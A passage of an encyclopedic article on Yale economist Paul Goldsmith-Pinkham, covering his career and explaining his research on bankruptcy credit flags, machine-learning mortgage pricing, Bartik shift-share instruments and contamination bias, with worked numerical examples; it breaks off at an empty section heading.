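# Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham: career, econometric research, teaching and public writing

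## Education, the New York Fed, Yale and research in finance

Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham is an economist at the Yale School of Management. He studies household debt, housing and banks, and works on econometrics, the statistical methods economists use to try to find causes in data. In 2026 he was an associate professor of finance at Yale and a Faculty Research Fellow of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the network through which many American economists circulate their working papers. Both posts are listed on the page for the *Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham Mini-Series on Claude Code for Applied Economists*, a set of webinars he gave for Markus' Academy, a series hosted by the Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier. Associate professors at many American universities have tenure, a permanent appointment, but he wrote "I do not have tenure" in *Research in the Time of AI*, a March 2026 newsletter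 post about what AI tools mean for academics. A July 2026 copy of the Yale SOM faculty list still includes him among the associate professors.

### From Swarthmore to Yale

He earned a bachelor's degree in economics from Swarthmore College in 2007, according to a biography from Research in Color, a mentoring organization for aspiring economists. The earliest article in EconPapers' index of his publications, *Details about Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham*, is a 2008 paper with Phil Everson that models goal scoring in sport with the Poisson distribution, the usual model for how often rare events occur.

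Before starting his doctorate, Goldsmith-Pinkham worked as a research analyst at the New York Fed, according to his Equitable Growth profile. The papers he published next were about the financial crisis. In a 2010 paper, he and Tanju Yorulmazer studied how the September 2007 run on Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank, and its subsequent rescue affected other banks. With Adam Ashcraft and James Vickery, he examined the credit ratings given during the credit boom to mortgage-backed securities, which are bonds paid out of pools of home loans. Peter Hull joined the three of them for a short 2011 article on ratings and prices in the subprime part of that market. Hull also co-wrote his main econometrics papers of the 2020s, according to the economics database RePEc. In 2023, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Yorulmazer returned to bank runs in a paper with Dong Beom Choi on the collapse of Silicon Valley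 Bank.

By 2010, Goldsmith-Pinkham was a doctoral student at Harvard and attending EC2120, Gary Chamberlain's econometrics class. After Chamberlain's death, Goldsmith-Pinkham posted the complete lecture notes on his website with the family's approval and called the class "an amazing experience for me as a young economist". David Scharfstein and Andrei Shleifer advised his 2015 dissertation, *Essays in Consumer and Corporate Finance*, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project. RePEc Genealogy lists the same advisers and year.

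That year he returned to the New York Fed as a financial economist in its research group. Some of his research there was closely related to the bank's own work. In 2016 he, Beverly Hirtle and David Lucca published a study of the content of bank supervision, which outsiders seldom see. The rest was about people in debt. He had already worked with Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang on a study that used differences in how bankruptcy judges rule to measure how debt relief affects the people who receive it. Equitable Growth says that at the Fed he studied the costs and benefits of laws that protect debtors. His two best-known finance papers also first circulated in this period, one in 2016 and the other in 2017.

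He moved to Yale in 2018 as an assistant professor. The paper on Bartik instruments, with Isaac Sorkin and Henry Swift, came out as a working paper the same year. A couple of years later, Research in Color grouped his research into consumer debt, bankruptcy and housing; econometrics that clarifies existing tools; and Covid-19. As part of the Covid-19 work, he and a large team ran randomized trials to test whether social media advertisements by doctors and nurses reduced holiday travel and infections.

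### Correlation, regression and instruments

Two years before he finished at Harvard, Goldsmith-Pinkham published *Social Networks and the Identification of Peer Effects* (2013) with Guido Imbens, who later shared the 2021 Nobel prize in economics for work on causal inference. It is his second most cited journal article, after the one on Bartik instruments, with 307 citations on EconPapers. A peer effect is the influence that friends or classmates have on a person's behavior. Economists use "identification" to mean whether any amount of data could reveal that influence.

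Students whose friends get good grades tend to get good grades themselves. This correlation could arise because good students improve their friends' grades, because ambitious students seek each other out without influencing one another, or because a group of friends shares an excellent teacher. Someone looking only at the grades couldn't tell these explanations apart.

The usual first response is regression, a statistical method that estimates how an outcome varies with one factor while holding others fixed. Here a researcher would compare students with the same family income, school and marks last year, some with high-scoring friends and some without, and see whether a gap remains. Regression can adjust only for factors that have been measured. The dataset doesn't measure ambition, so any remaining gap may still reflect differences in ambition.

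An instrumental variable, or instrument, can help estimate an effect when the data have no column for a factor such as ambition. It shifts the supposed cause and is related to the outcome in no other way. Suppose a college assigns first-year roommates by lottery, and roommates often become friends. The lottery affects who ends up with a high-scoring friend, and it doesn't depend on ambition. Suppose also that students assigned a high-scoring roommate are 50 percentage points more likely to have a high-scoring friend, and that their own grades average 0.1 points higher. If the lottery affects grades only through these friendships, then having a high-scoring friend raises grades by 0.1 divided by 0.5, or 0.2 points, on average for the students whose friendships the lottery changed.

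The estimate is valid only if the instrument is unrelated to the unobserved causes of the outcome, an assumption economists call exogeneity. A fair lottery does much to justify this assumption, because ambitious students are no more likely than others to draw a studious roommate. But a studious roommate may also keep the room quiet at night, and sleep helps grades whether or not the two become friends. The estimate of 0.2 would then include some of the effect of sleep. A larger sample would not fix this problem, and researchers cannot rule it out from the grades alone, so they have to argue from knowledge of how dormitories work. Few instruments in economics are as clean as a lottery, and much of Goldsmith-Pinkham's later econometric work examines what exogeneity means for more complicated instruments.

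### Who gains when lenders use machine learning

Mortgage lenders can use anything that correlates with default to price a loan, whether or not it causes default, and machine-learning methods are good at finding such correlations in large datasets. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tarun Ramadorai and Ansgar Walther (2022) asked which borrowers would gain if lenders adopted these methods. They explained a 2018 draft in plain language for VoxEU, a site where economists summarize their research.

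They took about 10 million American mortgages made between 2009 and 2013 and predicted default with two models. The traditional model was a logit, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes, in which income, credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house each raise or lower the predicted risk according to a simple formula. The newer model was a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Each tree splits borrowers into smaller and smaller groups, so the effect of income on predicted risk can depend on the borrower's credit score. Neither model used the borrower's race as an input.

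A borrower "wins" if the random forest assigns a lower risk of default than the logit did. About 65 percent of white non-Hispanic and Asian borrowers won, compared with about 50 percent of Black and Hispanic borrowers, so the new technology did not make most Black and Hispanic borrowers look riskier.

A flexible model could mark down more Black borrowers for two different reasons, and the paper's main contribution is a method for telling them apart. Suppose some combination of income, credit score and loan size is common among Black borrowers and rare among everyone else. The model could treat the combination as a stand-in for race and so bring back the information that the law keeps out, which the paper calls triangulation. Or the combination could predict default in its own right, and do so just as well for a white borrower who had it. The model would then mark down more Black borrowers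 without having inferred anything about race.

To separate the two, Fuster and colleagues went from the old model to the new one in two steps. They first added the borrower's race to the logit, then replaced the logit with the forest while keeping race as an input. If the forest's advantage lay in inferring race, most of the improvement in accuracy should have come at the first step, because a model that already has race as an input doesn't need to infer it. Less than 10 percent did, on each of three measures of accuracy. The exact share depends on the order of the steps, but they found that the conclusion did not. This is a problem for regulators, because a rule that removes inputs suspected of standing in for race targets triangulation and, given these results, would probably leave most of the disparity in place.

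To estimate how the predicted risks would affect lending, the paper used both sets of predictions in a model of the mortgage market, in which lenders decide whom to accept and what to charge. The unequal pattern carried over to the interest rates offered to borrowers who got a loan, but machine learning helped the disadvantaged groups get accepted for loans.

The lender is hypothetical and no bank was observed switching methods, so the results describe what would happen if lenders acted on these predictions as the model assumes. Loan officers may know things about an applicant that no dataset records, and a bank may overrule its own score or change the products it sells. The data also consist of loans that lenders made, so predictions about applicants whom the old methods turned away are partly extrapolation. Mortgage lending was unusually tight in the years after the crisis, which makes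 the pool of accepted borrowers selective.

Fuster and colleagues also held the data fixed and changed only the algorithm. In *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson examined the data instead. They found that widely used credit scores are noisier indicators of default for groups that lenders have traditionally under-served. They also found that the noise comes mainly from the credit files, which are often thin, and much less from badly fitting models, so better prediction technology cannot remove most of it. In their simulations of the American mortgage market, making the scores equally precise for everyone narrowed the disparities. If they are right, the choice between a logit and a random forest matters less than the quality of the data.

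### What happens when a bankruptcy leaves the record

When Americans go bankrupt, a "flag" stays on their credit reports for years. Lenders and some employers look at these reports; in one national survey, 52 percent of respondents thought that employers typically use credit scores to decide whom to hire. In *Bad Credit, No Problem?* (2020), Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Neale Mahoney and Jae Song measured what happens to borrowing and work when the flag disappears.

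The paper compares two groups of bankruptcy filers whose flags are removed from their credit reports at different times. Comparing people with flags to people without them would not isolate the flag's effect, because the two groups also differ in the things that lead to bankruptcy. Most filers choose between two chapters of the bankruptcy code. Under Chapter 7, they give up any assets the law does not exempt, and the court cancels most of their unsecured debts. Under Chapter 13, they keep most of their assets and repay part of the debt over three to five years. Credit bureaus must delete a Chapter 7 flag after ten years, but all three national bureaus voluntarily delete a Chapter 13 flag after seven. At the seven-year mark, only Chapter 13 filers lose their flags.

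This allows a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change over time in a group affected by a policy with the change in an unaffected group. The design requires that the two groups would have moved in parallel if no flag had been removed, but they can differ in other ways. Here, 41.3 percent of the Chapter 13 filers had a mortgage, compared with 33.1 percent of the Chapter 7 filers. Nobody can observe directly whether the groups would have moved in parallel, but in the January 2019 version of the paper, Dobbie and colleagues showed that for most outcomes they moved in close parallel in the years before the seven-year mark. That is about as much reassurance as this kind of study can give.

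For borrowing they used credit-bureau records on roughly 300,000 people, from a panel that the New York Fed keeps. For work they matched court filings to the tax records of 3.5 million people at the Social Security Administration. When the flag came off, credit scores jumped by 9 points from an average of 594. That sounds like little, but lenders responded strongly:

| Outcome | Average before removal | Estimated effect of removal |
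|---|---|---|
| Credit card limit, after three years | $2,784 | up $1,328 |
| Credit card balance, after three years | $1,819 | up $781 |
| Share with a mortgage, after one year | 41.0% | up 2.0 percentage points |

The mortgage effect came entirely from people whose bankruptcy flags were removed between 2008 and 2011. Before the crash, subprime lenders seem to have been willing to lend even to people with a bankruptcy on file.

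After three years the estimated gain in employment was only 0.2 percentage points, and the sample was large enough to rule out, at 95 percent confidence, a gain above 0.4 percentage points in employment or 0.4 percent in earnings. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Dobbie and colleagues called this a "precise zero effect" in the New York Fed version of the paper. By 2019 they preferred "economically small effects", which better describes an estimate with a margin of error.

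The flag seems to matter much more to lenders than to employers. Two findings suggest this isn't because opposing effects on employment cancel out. A clean report could make employers keener to hire someone, while easier borrowing makes that person feel less need to take a job. But higher demand for workers and a smaller supply would raise wages, and Goldsmith-Pinkham and his coauthors found no rise in earnings. They also found that bans on employers' credit checks in 11 states had no effect on employment. These bans don't affect lending, so easier borrowing should not have offset any gain in hiring.

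They favor the explanation that an old bankruptcy is informative to lenders but not to employers. After a bankruptcy flag comes off, new lenders and employers can no longer see it, but the researchers can. Among people with similar credit scores, those with a hidden flag were 5.2 percentage points more likely to fall behind on a credit card within three years, compared with a rate of 19.3 percent among people who had never filed. For mortgages, the difference was 11.1 points on a base of 11.7 percent, close to a doubling. But among workers who started in the same industry at similar pay, the chance of holding the same job three years later differed by at most 0.9 points between those with and without a hidden flag, on a base of 35.2 percent.

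In Sweden, by contrast, Marieke Bos, Emily Breza and Andres Liberman found that deleting past defaults from credit reports raised employment by about 3 percentage points and earnings by about 7 percent within a year. Dobbie and colleagues respond that a bad mark is a much worse sign about a borrower in Sweden, because falling behind on debt is far rarer there. Fewer than 1 percent of Swedish households had a mortgage in arrears, while about a fifth of American households had been late on some payment. This explanation is plausible, but it was made after the fact, and nothing in the American data tests it.

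"To potential employers, it's just not a big deal," Goldsmith-Pinkham said of bankruptcy in Yale Alumni Magazine's *Bankruptcy?*, when the pandemic seemed likely to bring a wave of filings. The paper supports a narrower claim, because it measures the effect of removing seven-year-old bankruptcy flags from Chapter 13 filers who had completed a repayment plan. Employers might well take a different view of a recent bankruptcy or a loan now in default, so the authors are wary of using their estimates to judge a complete ban on credit checks in hiring.

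## The paper on Bartik instruments

When employers in a city want more workers, they bid up pay, and employment and wages rise together. When more people want to live there, perhaps because the city has cleaned up its waterfront, employment also rises, but the newcomers compete for jobs and hold wages down. A regression of wage growth on employment growth mixes these two effects, so economists can't use it to find how much wages must rise to bring in 1 percent more workers. Estimating that number, the inverse elasticity of labor supply, requires an instrument that shifts employers' demand for labor and is unrelated to changes in people's willingness to work in the city.

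The usual choice is the Bartik, or shift-share, instrument. It takes its name from Timothy Bartik, who used it in a 1991 book, and Olivier Blanchard and Lawrence Katz popularized it the next year. It predicts each place's employment growth from the industries the place started with:

B_l = Σ_k z_lk g_k

Here the share z_lk is the fraction of place l's workers who were in industry k at the start, and the shock g_k is the national growth rate of industry k. Suppose three industries grow nationally by 10, 5 and 0 percent. Predicted growth is 6.5 percent in a town with 50, 30 and 20 percent of its workers in those industries, and 2.5 percent in a town with 10, 30 and 60 percent.

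The prediction leaves out how each industry grew locally compared with the rest of the country. That part of employment growth causes the trouble, because a cleaner waterfront would make a city's industries outgrow their national averages. But being able to calculate B_l from employment data doesn't make it a valid instrument. In *Bartik Instruments*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Sorkin and Swift (2018) asked what a researcher has to assume for it to be valid.

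### From one instrument to many

Their argument is easiest to see with two industries. The shares add up to one, so the second share is 1 − z_l1, and the instrument becomes:

B_l = g_2 + (g_1 − g_2) z_l1

The growth rates are the same for every town, so B_l varies only with the first industry's share. Multiplying an instrument by a constant or adding a constant to it doesn't change the estimate. Using B_l therefore gives the same estimate as using the first industry's share without the growth rates.

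With more industries, the growth rates do affect the answer, because they determine how the shares combine. Let Z be a table of shares with a row for each place and a column for each industry, and let G be the list of growth rates, so that B = ZG. Let X and Y be employment growth and wage growth after adjusting for any controls. The Bartik estimate is B′Y / B′X. A researcher could instead treat every share as a separate instrument and combine them by the generalized method of moments, a standard technique in which a matrix W sets how much each instrument counts:

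β = X′ZWZ′Y / X′ZWZ′X

If W = GG′, the top of this fraction is (X′B)(B′Y) and the bottom is (X′B)(B′X). X′B is a single number, so it cancels and leaves the Bartik estimate.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that in the usual application, researchers need to defend the assumption that the shares are exogenous, meaning that a place's initial mix of industries is unrelated to the unobserved causes of its later wage growth. Oil towns can differ from university towns in many ways, and can always have paid more, without violating this assumption, because the outcome is a change in wages. The assumption fails if wages in oil towns would have grown at a different rate even without the change in demand for labor. Difference-in-differences studies rely on the same kind of assumption, and a Bartik estimate pools many such comparisons, one for each industry.

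Goldsmith-Pinkham and his colleagues narrowed their claim as they revised the paper. In the March 2018 abstract, they wrote that the growth rates affect only the instrument's relevance, meaning its power to predict employment growth. The July 2018 draft of *Bartik Instruments* limits the claim about shares to "most applications", and the version that the *American Economic Review* published in 2020 refers to the "typical use" of the instrument. The qualification matters because the result depends on how the data is assumed to grow. If the number of places grows while the number of industries stays fixed, the estimate generally converges to the true value only when the shares are exogenous. If the number of industries grows too, random shocks can make the estimate converge without exogenous shares.

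### How much each industry counts

Since the instrument combines many shares, a reader may want to know which ones drive the result. Let c_k be the covariance of industry k's share with employment growth, and d_k its covariance with wage growth. Using that share alone as the instrument gives the estimate β_k = d_k / c_k. The Bartik estimate is a weighted sum of these:

β = Σ_k α_k β_k, where α_k = g_k c_k / Σ_j g_j c_j

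The α's are Rotemberg weights, after Julio Rotemberg, who derived the general decomposition in 1983. They add up to one, but some can be negative. Here is an invented example with three industries:

| Industry | National growth | Covariance with employment growth | Covariance with wage growth | Own estimate | Weight | Weight after subtracting mean growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
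| B | 0.05 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 1.0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| C | 0 | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.4 |

Growth times the covariance with employment is 0.06 for A, −0.01 for B and 0 for C, for a total of 0.05. Dividing each by the total gives weights of 1.2, −0.2 and 0. The Bartik estimate is then 1.2 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.4.

The last column shows a difficulty, which is that subtracting the same number from every growth rate changes the weights but not the estimate. The estimate stays the same because the shares add up to one in every place, so each column of covariances adds up to zero. Mean growth is 0.05, and subtracting it turns the growth rates into 0.05, 0 and −0.05. The weights become 0.6, 0 and 0.4, so industry C's weight rises from zero to 0.4 even though the data haven't changed. The estimate is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25, which is again 0.4.

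A researcher could even give an awkward industry a weight of zero by subtracting its growth rate from all the others. To rule this out, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues always subtract the simple mean when the shares add up to one. They prove that this gives the average of the weights from zeroing out each industry in turn. In the example, zeroing out A gives weights of 0, 0.2 and 0.8, zeroing out B gives 0.6, 0 and 0.4, and zeroing out C gives 1.2, −0.2 and 0. The averages are 0.6, 0 and 0.4. The rule is sensible but still a convention. It makes little difference in their labor supply data, where the largest weight is 0.229 with the subtraction and 0.204 without it, and the same eight industries have the largest weights either way.

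The weights also measure how much a mistake about one industry affects the overall estimate. If an industry has a weight of 0.6 and its own estimate is off by 10 percent of the true effect, this adds an error of 6 percent to the overall estimate. A researcher should therefore put the most effort into defending the industries with the largest weights. Negative weights are harmless if the effect is the same everywhere. If it varies from place to place, the Bartik estimate may subtract some places' effects instead of averaging them in, and is then hard to interpret.

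### Oil towns, Mexican immigrants and Chinese imports

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues included two applications in the 2020 article, on labor supply and on the wages of immigrants, and put a third, on Chinese imports, in the online appendix. They recommend three checks for each. The first looks at whether places with a lot of a high-weight industry differ in other ways that could affect the outcome. The second is for trends that began before the shock. The third compares the Bartik estimate with other ways of combining the same shares, and adds overidentification tests, which ask whether the separate instruments disagree by more than chance would allow. The November 2019 revision of the working paper gives these results, all with controls:

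| | Labor supply | Immigrants, high school level | Immigrants, college level | Chinese imports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.63 | −0.03 | −0.06 | −0.17 |
| Bartik estimate | 1.22 | −0.04 | −0.08 | −0.60 |
| Range of four other estimators | 0.67 to 2.69 | −0.04 to 0.02 | −0.07 to 0.04 | −1.94 to −0.21 |
| Largest weight | Oil and gas, 0.23 | Mexico, 0.48 | Philippines, 0.15 | Electronic computers, 0.18 |
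| Variation in weights that the shocks explain | under 1% | 98% | 59% | 18% |

The labor supply application covers 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties that share a labor market, and 228 industries from 1980 to 2010. The estimate of 1.22 means that wages must rise by about 1.2 percent to bring in 1 percent more workers. Five industries together have over 40 percent of the positive weight: oil and gas extraction, motor vehicles, a leftover category that includes the military, guided missiles, and blast furnaces. Oil and gas accounts for only about 0.6 percent of employment, but it is concentrated in a few places, and an industry's concentration predicts its weight much better than its national growth does.

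This is the textbook use of the instrument, and it does badly on the checks. Several of the high-weight shares are correlated with the proportion of residents born in the United States. Immigration economists use the immigrant share to predict labor supply, so an instrument that should shift only demand is related to a predictor of supply. The other estimators disagree widely, and the overidentification tests reject. The data include no earlier period in which to check for trends. Differences in labor supply between places could explain some of these results, but the negative weights sum to −0.37, so the estimate is probably not an average of those different effects.

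The immigration application follows a 2009 study by David Card of how closely immigrants and natives with similar schooling compete for jobs. New arrivals tend to settle where their compatriots already live, so the shares measure where immigrants from each of 38 countries or groups of countries lived in 1980, and the shocks are the numbers who arrived in the 1990s. For workers at the high school level, a 10 percent rise in immigrants' hours relative to natives' lowers immigrants' relative wages by about 0.4 percent. Mexico has almost half the weight, so the study largely compares cities that had many Mexican immigrants in 1980 with cities that had few. The Mexican shares predicted a larger wage gap in 2000 but not in 1980 or 1990, as expected if the arrivals of the 1990s caused it.

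The college-level results are less convincing. Cities with more Filipino immigrants in 1980 had as large a wage gap in 1980 and 1990 as in 2000, so nothing seems to have changed when the new arrivals came. Two of the three overidentification tests found no problem, but such tests can detect one only when the instruments give different estimates. Immigration from a given country tends to continue for decades, and if that biases the estimates for every country in a similar way, the tests can miss the bias.

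For their third application, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Sorkin and Swift (2020, *Online Appendix for Bartik Instruments*) re-examined a well-known 2013 study by David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson. That study found that an extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker lowered the share of people employed in manufacturing by 0.60 percentage points. It used the growth of Chinese imports in other rich countries as its shocks. Autor, Dorn and Hanson had stressed labor-intensive goods such as shoes, luggage and toys. Toys have the second-largest weight, but the rest of the top five are electronic computers, audio and video equipment, telephone equipment and computer peripherals. Together, the five industries have half the weight. Technology was changing quickly in most of them and could have cut jobs even without Chinese imports.

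The checks raise concerns here too. Places that made toys, audio equipment or telephones were already on different paths before the surge in imports. The two computer industries look better, with no effect in 1990 or 2000 and a sharp fall by 2007, but both show an unexplained effect in 1980. All the estimators gave a negative effect, though its size varied. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues think the shares assumption might still be defensible in this setting, and suggest keeping only industries in which China's own growing advantage clearly drove the imports.

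### The case for the shocks

Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel (2018), in *Quasi-Experimental Shift-Share Research Designs*, defended the instrument on the opposite grounds, allowing the shares to be related to anything but requiring the shocks to be as good as random. Hull was already one of Goldsmith-Pinkham's coauthors, and each team thanks members of the other in its paper.

They have their own equivalence result. The top of the Bartik fraction is a double sum, Σ_l Σ_k z_lk g_k y_l, where y_l is wage growth in place l. Adding up over industries first gives the usual regression across places. Adding up over places first gives a regression across industries, in which each industry's outcome is the average wage growth of the places where it is concentrated, and its national shock is the instrument. Both regressions give the same number because only the order of addition has changed, so algebra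 can't settle which assumption a study relies on.

Random shocks could be enough if, for example, a government awarded subsidies to industries by lottery. Software towns might have fast wage growth for other reasons, which would violate the shares assumption. But software is as likely to lose the lottery as to win it, and across hundreds of industries such errors tend to cancel. This requires many largely independent shocks, and no industry can be so large that its draw determines the result.

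Borusyak and colleagues also raise a serious objection to relying on the shares. Automation spreads through industries nationally, and it affects places according to the same shares that measure their exposure to Chinese imports. If the researcher can't observe automation, the shares are correlated with an unobserved cause of job losses, so they are not exogenous. If the researcher relies on the shocks instead, automation doesn't bias the estimate as long as the industries it affected most were not also the ones in which Chinese imports grew fastest.

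Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues accept the mathematics but doubt that it fits the China study, because they find it hard to imagine Chinese exporters picking industries almost at random. They also note that in the rival paper, the estimated effect was one-sixth as large and no longer statistically significant after controls for broad industry groups, which make random shocks more believable. Borusyak and colleagues tested the same data and found support for treating the shocks as random. The original study has features that fit each account. Measuring imports in other rich countries makes sense as a way to clean up the shocks, while measuring the shares ten years earlier is easier to explain if the shares are what matters.

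### Margins of error

Even a valid instrument can give misleading confidence intervals. In *Shift-Share Designs*, Adão, Kolesár and Morales (2018) combined real data on 722 commuting zones, covering changes in employment and wages between 2000 and 2007 and the shares of 396 manufacturing industries, with 30,000 sets of computer-generated shocks. Because these shocks could not have affected employment or wages, a test at the 5 percent level should find an effect in about 5 percent of the samples. With the usual standard errors, the test found an effect in up to 55 percent. Allowing for similarities among places in the same state lowered the worst case only to about 45 percent.

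Two towns with similar industries tend to have similar unexplained wage growth, even at opposite ends of the country, because the same unobserved national events affect both, so they aren't independent evidence. Adão and colleagues derived standard errors that in effect group the data by industry instead of by geography. With these, the confidence intervals in the China study became 23 to 66 percent wider, although the effects remained statistically significant. The intervals for labor supply hardly changed. Borusyak and colleagues offer a simpler remedy, running the equivalent regression across industries and using its standard errors.

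Both remedies assume random shocks, but the placebo exercise is also relevant to the shares account. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues treat places as independent and list this as a limitation. If towns with similar industries share unexplained wage growth, unobserved industry shocks like automation are probably common, and Borusyak and colleagues say such shocks undermine the shares assumption. However, the exercise included no controls, and good ones might remove much of the similarity in the towns' unexplained wage growth.

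### Choosing between the accounts

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues advise researchers to pick one assumption and defend it, since a study will rarely satisfy both. They think a researcher who explains the design with two industries, or focuses on what happened to a few, is relying on the assumption about the shares. That assumption suits a sudden event that hit a few identifiable industries or groups, where the researcher can argue that nothing else happened to the exposed places at the same time. A change in tariffs is one example. The immigration study at the high school level is another, because one country has almost half the weight, so errors are unlikely to cancel out.

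The shocks account suits studies with many separate shocks and some reason to think they are haphazard. Borusyak and colleagues give the example of changes in the cost of shipping different goods to Denmark from different countries. Estimating labor supply, the instrument's original use, is difficult to justify under either account. The shares do poorly on the checks, and an industry's national growth partly reflects changes in the supply of workers, so it isn't purely a shock to demand. Borusyak and colleagues handle this by treating national growth as a noisy measure of an underlying demand shock, which requires further assumptions about the noise.

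Economists cite the paper widely. EconPapers lists 262 citations for the working-paper version, not counting those of the journal article. Its methods have also spread to other disciplines. A guide for political scientists, *Shift-Share Designs in Political Science* (2026), links the shares assumption to studies that emphasize how similar the units are apart from their exposure to a common shock. It recommends testing whether the shares are related to other characteristics of the units, and reporting the checks for the shares with the largest absolute weights alongside those for the whole instrument. It also warns against reading too much into a failed overidentification test, because if the effect varies from place to place, estimates from different shares can differ even when every share is exogenous.

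## Contamination bias, judge leniency and event studies

Bartik estimates can be hard to interpret when an effect varies from place to place. In *Contamination Bias in Linear Regressions*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2024) found a related problem in a much more common tool, regressions that compare several treatments at once. If effects vary, the estimated effect of one treatment can include the effects of the others, which they call contamination bias. This can happen even when treatments are assigned at random. Michal Kolesár, an econometrician at Princeton, had also worked on the placebo study of shift-share standard errors.

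### Two treatments in one regression

Their running example is Project STAR, a 1980s experiment in which 79 Tennessee elementary schools randomly assigned kindergartners to small classes, regular classes, or regular classes with a teaching aide. The proportions differed between schools, so the regression has to control for the school. Otherwise, a school with strong students and many small classes would make small classes look effective.

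With a single treatment, this works well. Joshua Angrist showed in 1998 that the regression then gives a weighted average of the effects in each school, with no negative weights. A second treatment breaks this result. Suppose there are two schools of equal size. Small classes have no effect in either, while an aide has no effect in school A but raises scores by 1 in school B. The regression should find that small classes do nothing, but its estimate is −0.47. The table compares the true average scores with those that the regression predicts:

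| | Regular class | Small class | Class with aide |
|---|---|---|---|
| School A: share of students | 50% | 5% | 45% |
| School A: true score | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| School A: predicted score | −0.11 | −0.57 | 0.18 |
| School B: share of students | 10% | 45% | 45% |
| School B: true score | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| School B: predicted score | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.82 |

The regression estimates a separate starting level for each school but a single aide effect for both, 0.29. That is far too low for school B, where almost half the students have an aide and score 1, so the regression makes up much of the difference by raising school B's starting level to 0.53. This level is too high for the school's regular classes, but they hold only 10 percent of its students. It would also be too high for the small classes, which hold 45 percent, so the best fit includes a negative small-class effect that brings their predicted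 score back to nearly zero. School A has too few students in small classes to correct this.

In general, the estimate for small classes is the sum of two terms:

β₁ = E[λ₁₁(W) τ₁(W)] + E[λ₁₂(W) τ₂(W)]

Here W is the school, τ₁(W) and τ₂(W) are the effects of small classes and aides in that school, and E is the average over students. The weights λ₁₁ are never negative and average one, so the first term is a weighted average of small-class effects. The contamination weights λ₁₂ average zero. In the example they are about 0.93 in school A and −0.93 in school B, so the second term is (0.93 × 0 − 0.93 × 1) / 2, or about −0.47.

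Since the contamination weights average zero, the second term is their covariance with the effects of aides. It is zero if aides are equally effective everywhere, or if every school uses the same proportions. It is small if the schools where aides work best don't tend to have unusual proportions.

### Removing the contamination

One remedy is to let each treatment's effect differ by school, then average over all students. In the example this gives the right answers, 0 for small classes and 0.5 for aides. But it needs every kind of student to have a reasonable chance of receiving every treatment, and the estimates become very imprecise when some kinds have almost no chance of receiving one of them.

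A researcher can instead drop the students with aides when estimating the effect of small classes, and drop those in small classes when estimating the effect of aides. This gives the most weight to schools where the comparison is most informative. The small-class estimate is again 0, with 64 percent of its weight on school B, but the aide estimate is 0.26, because 74 percent of its weight is on school A. Comparing the two treatments would therefore mean comparing different mixes of schools, so Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also derived a single set of weights for all treatments. School B then gets 61 percent of the weight in both estimates, which makes the aide estimate 0.61. All of these estimates are valid, but they weight the schools differently. The researchers' software package, multe, calculates all three kinds of estimate.

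Similar contamination can arise in difference-in-differences studies, where the effects one, two and three years after a policy count as separate treatments. *When can we get away with using the two-way fixed effects regression?* (2025) argues that the usual remedies make estimates considerably noisier because they either discard data or add many parameters. It proposes statistical tests to help researchers decide whether the simple regression is good enough. This approach is reasonable when data are scarce, although the tests may have little chance of detecting the bias in a small dataset.

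### How much it matters in published studies

Contamination bias in Project STAR was small. The estimated effect of small classes on test scores is 5.31 percentile points, of which contamination accounts for 0.16. Removing contamination raises the estimated effect of aides from 0.21 to 0.39, but with a standard error of 0.71, that is still indistinguishable from zero. The effects varied widely between schools, with standard deviations of 10.9 points for small classes and 9.1 for aides, but they were only weakly related to the contamination weights. If the same effects had been distributed among the schools in the worst possible way, the bias could have reached about 1.6 points in either direction.

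Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár then searched a decade of papers in the American Economic Association's data archive and re-analyzed five more experiments and three observational studies of racial disparities. In the observational studies, the regression treats each racial group as a "treatment", so the estimated gap for Black people can include some of the gap for Hispanic people. The researchers found no evidence of contamination in any of the six experiments but statistically significant contamination in two of the three observational studies.

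This fits the theory, because contamination requires the chance of receiving each treatment to vary with the controls. The standard deviation of that chance was between 0.02 and 0.14 in the five additional experiments, and between 0.24 and 0.31 in the observational studies. Three studies, all about race, are too few to show how common the problem is. The third is also not very reassuring, because only 620 of its 4,037 observations were suitable for the full analysis.

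### Bankruptcy judges

People whose bankruptcy cases succeed may do better afterwards because they were in less trouble beforehand. To address this problem, Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Yang (2017) used a leniency design in *Consumer Bankruptcy and Financial Health*. Such a design uses the random assignment of cases to stricter or more lenient decision-makers as an instrument. Bankruptcy courts assign judges at random, and some judges dismiss Chapter 13 cases more readily than others. If filers assigned to lenient judges end up with fewer repossessions, the likely reason is that more of them received protection.

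Dobbie and colleagues linked court filings from 2002 to 2005 to credit bureau records. They estimated that Chapter 13 protection:

- reduced an index of adverse events, such as repossessions and civil judgments, by 0.323 standard deviations;
- raised the probability of owning a home by 13.2 percentage points;
- cut debt in collections by $1,333, with little effect on open unsecured debt.

In an earlier draft, Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Yang (2015) also found that protection raised credit scores by 14.9 points over the first five years.

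These estimates compare protected filers with dismissed ones, so they don't show that protection leaves people better off than when they filed. Dobbie and Song (2015), in *Debt Relief and Debtor Outcomes*, used the same design and found that protection raised annual earnings by $5,562 and lowered five-year mortality by 1.2 percentage points. But these differences arose mainly because dismissed filers' outcomes worsened, not because protected filers' outcomes improved. The estimates also concern borderline cases, which some judges would approve and others would dismiss, because the design relies on that disagreement.

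### Too many judges

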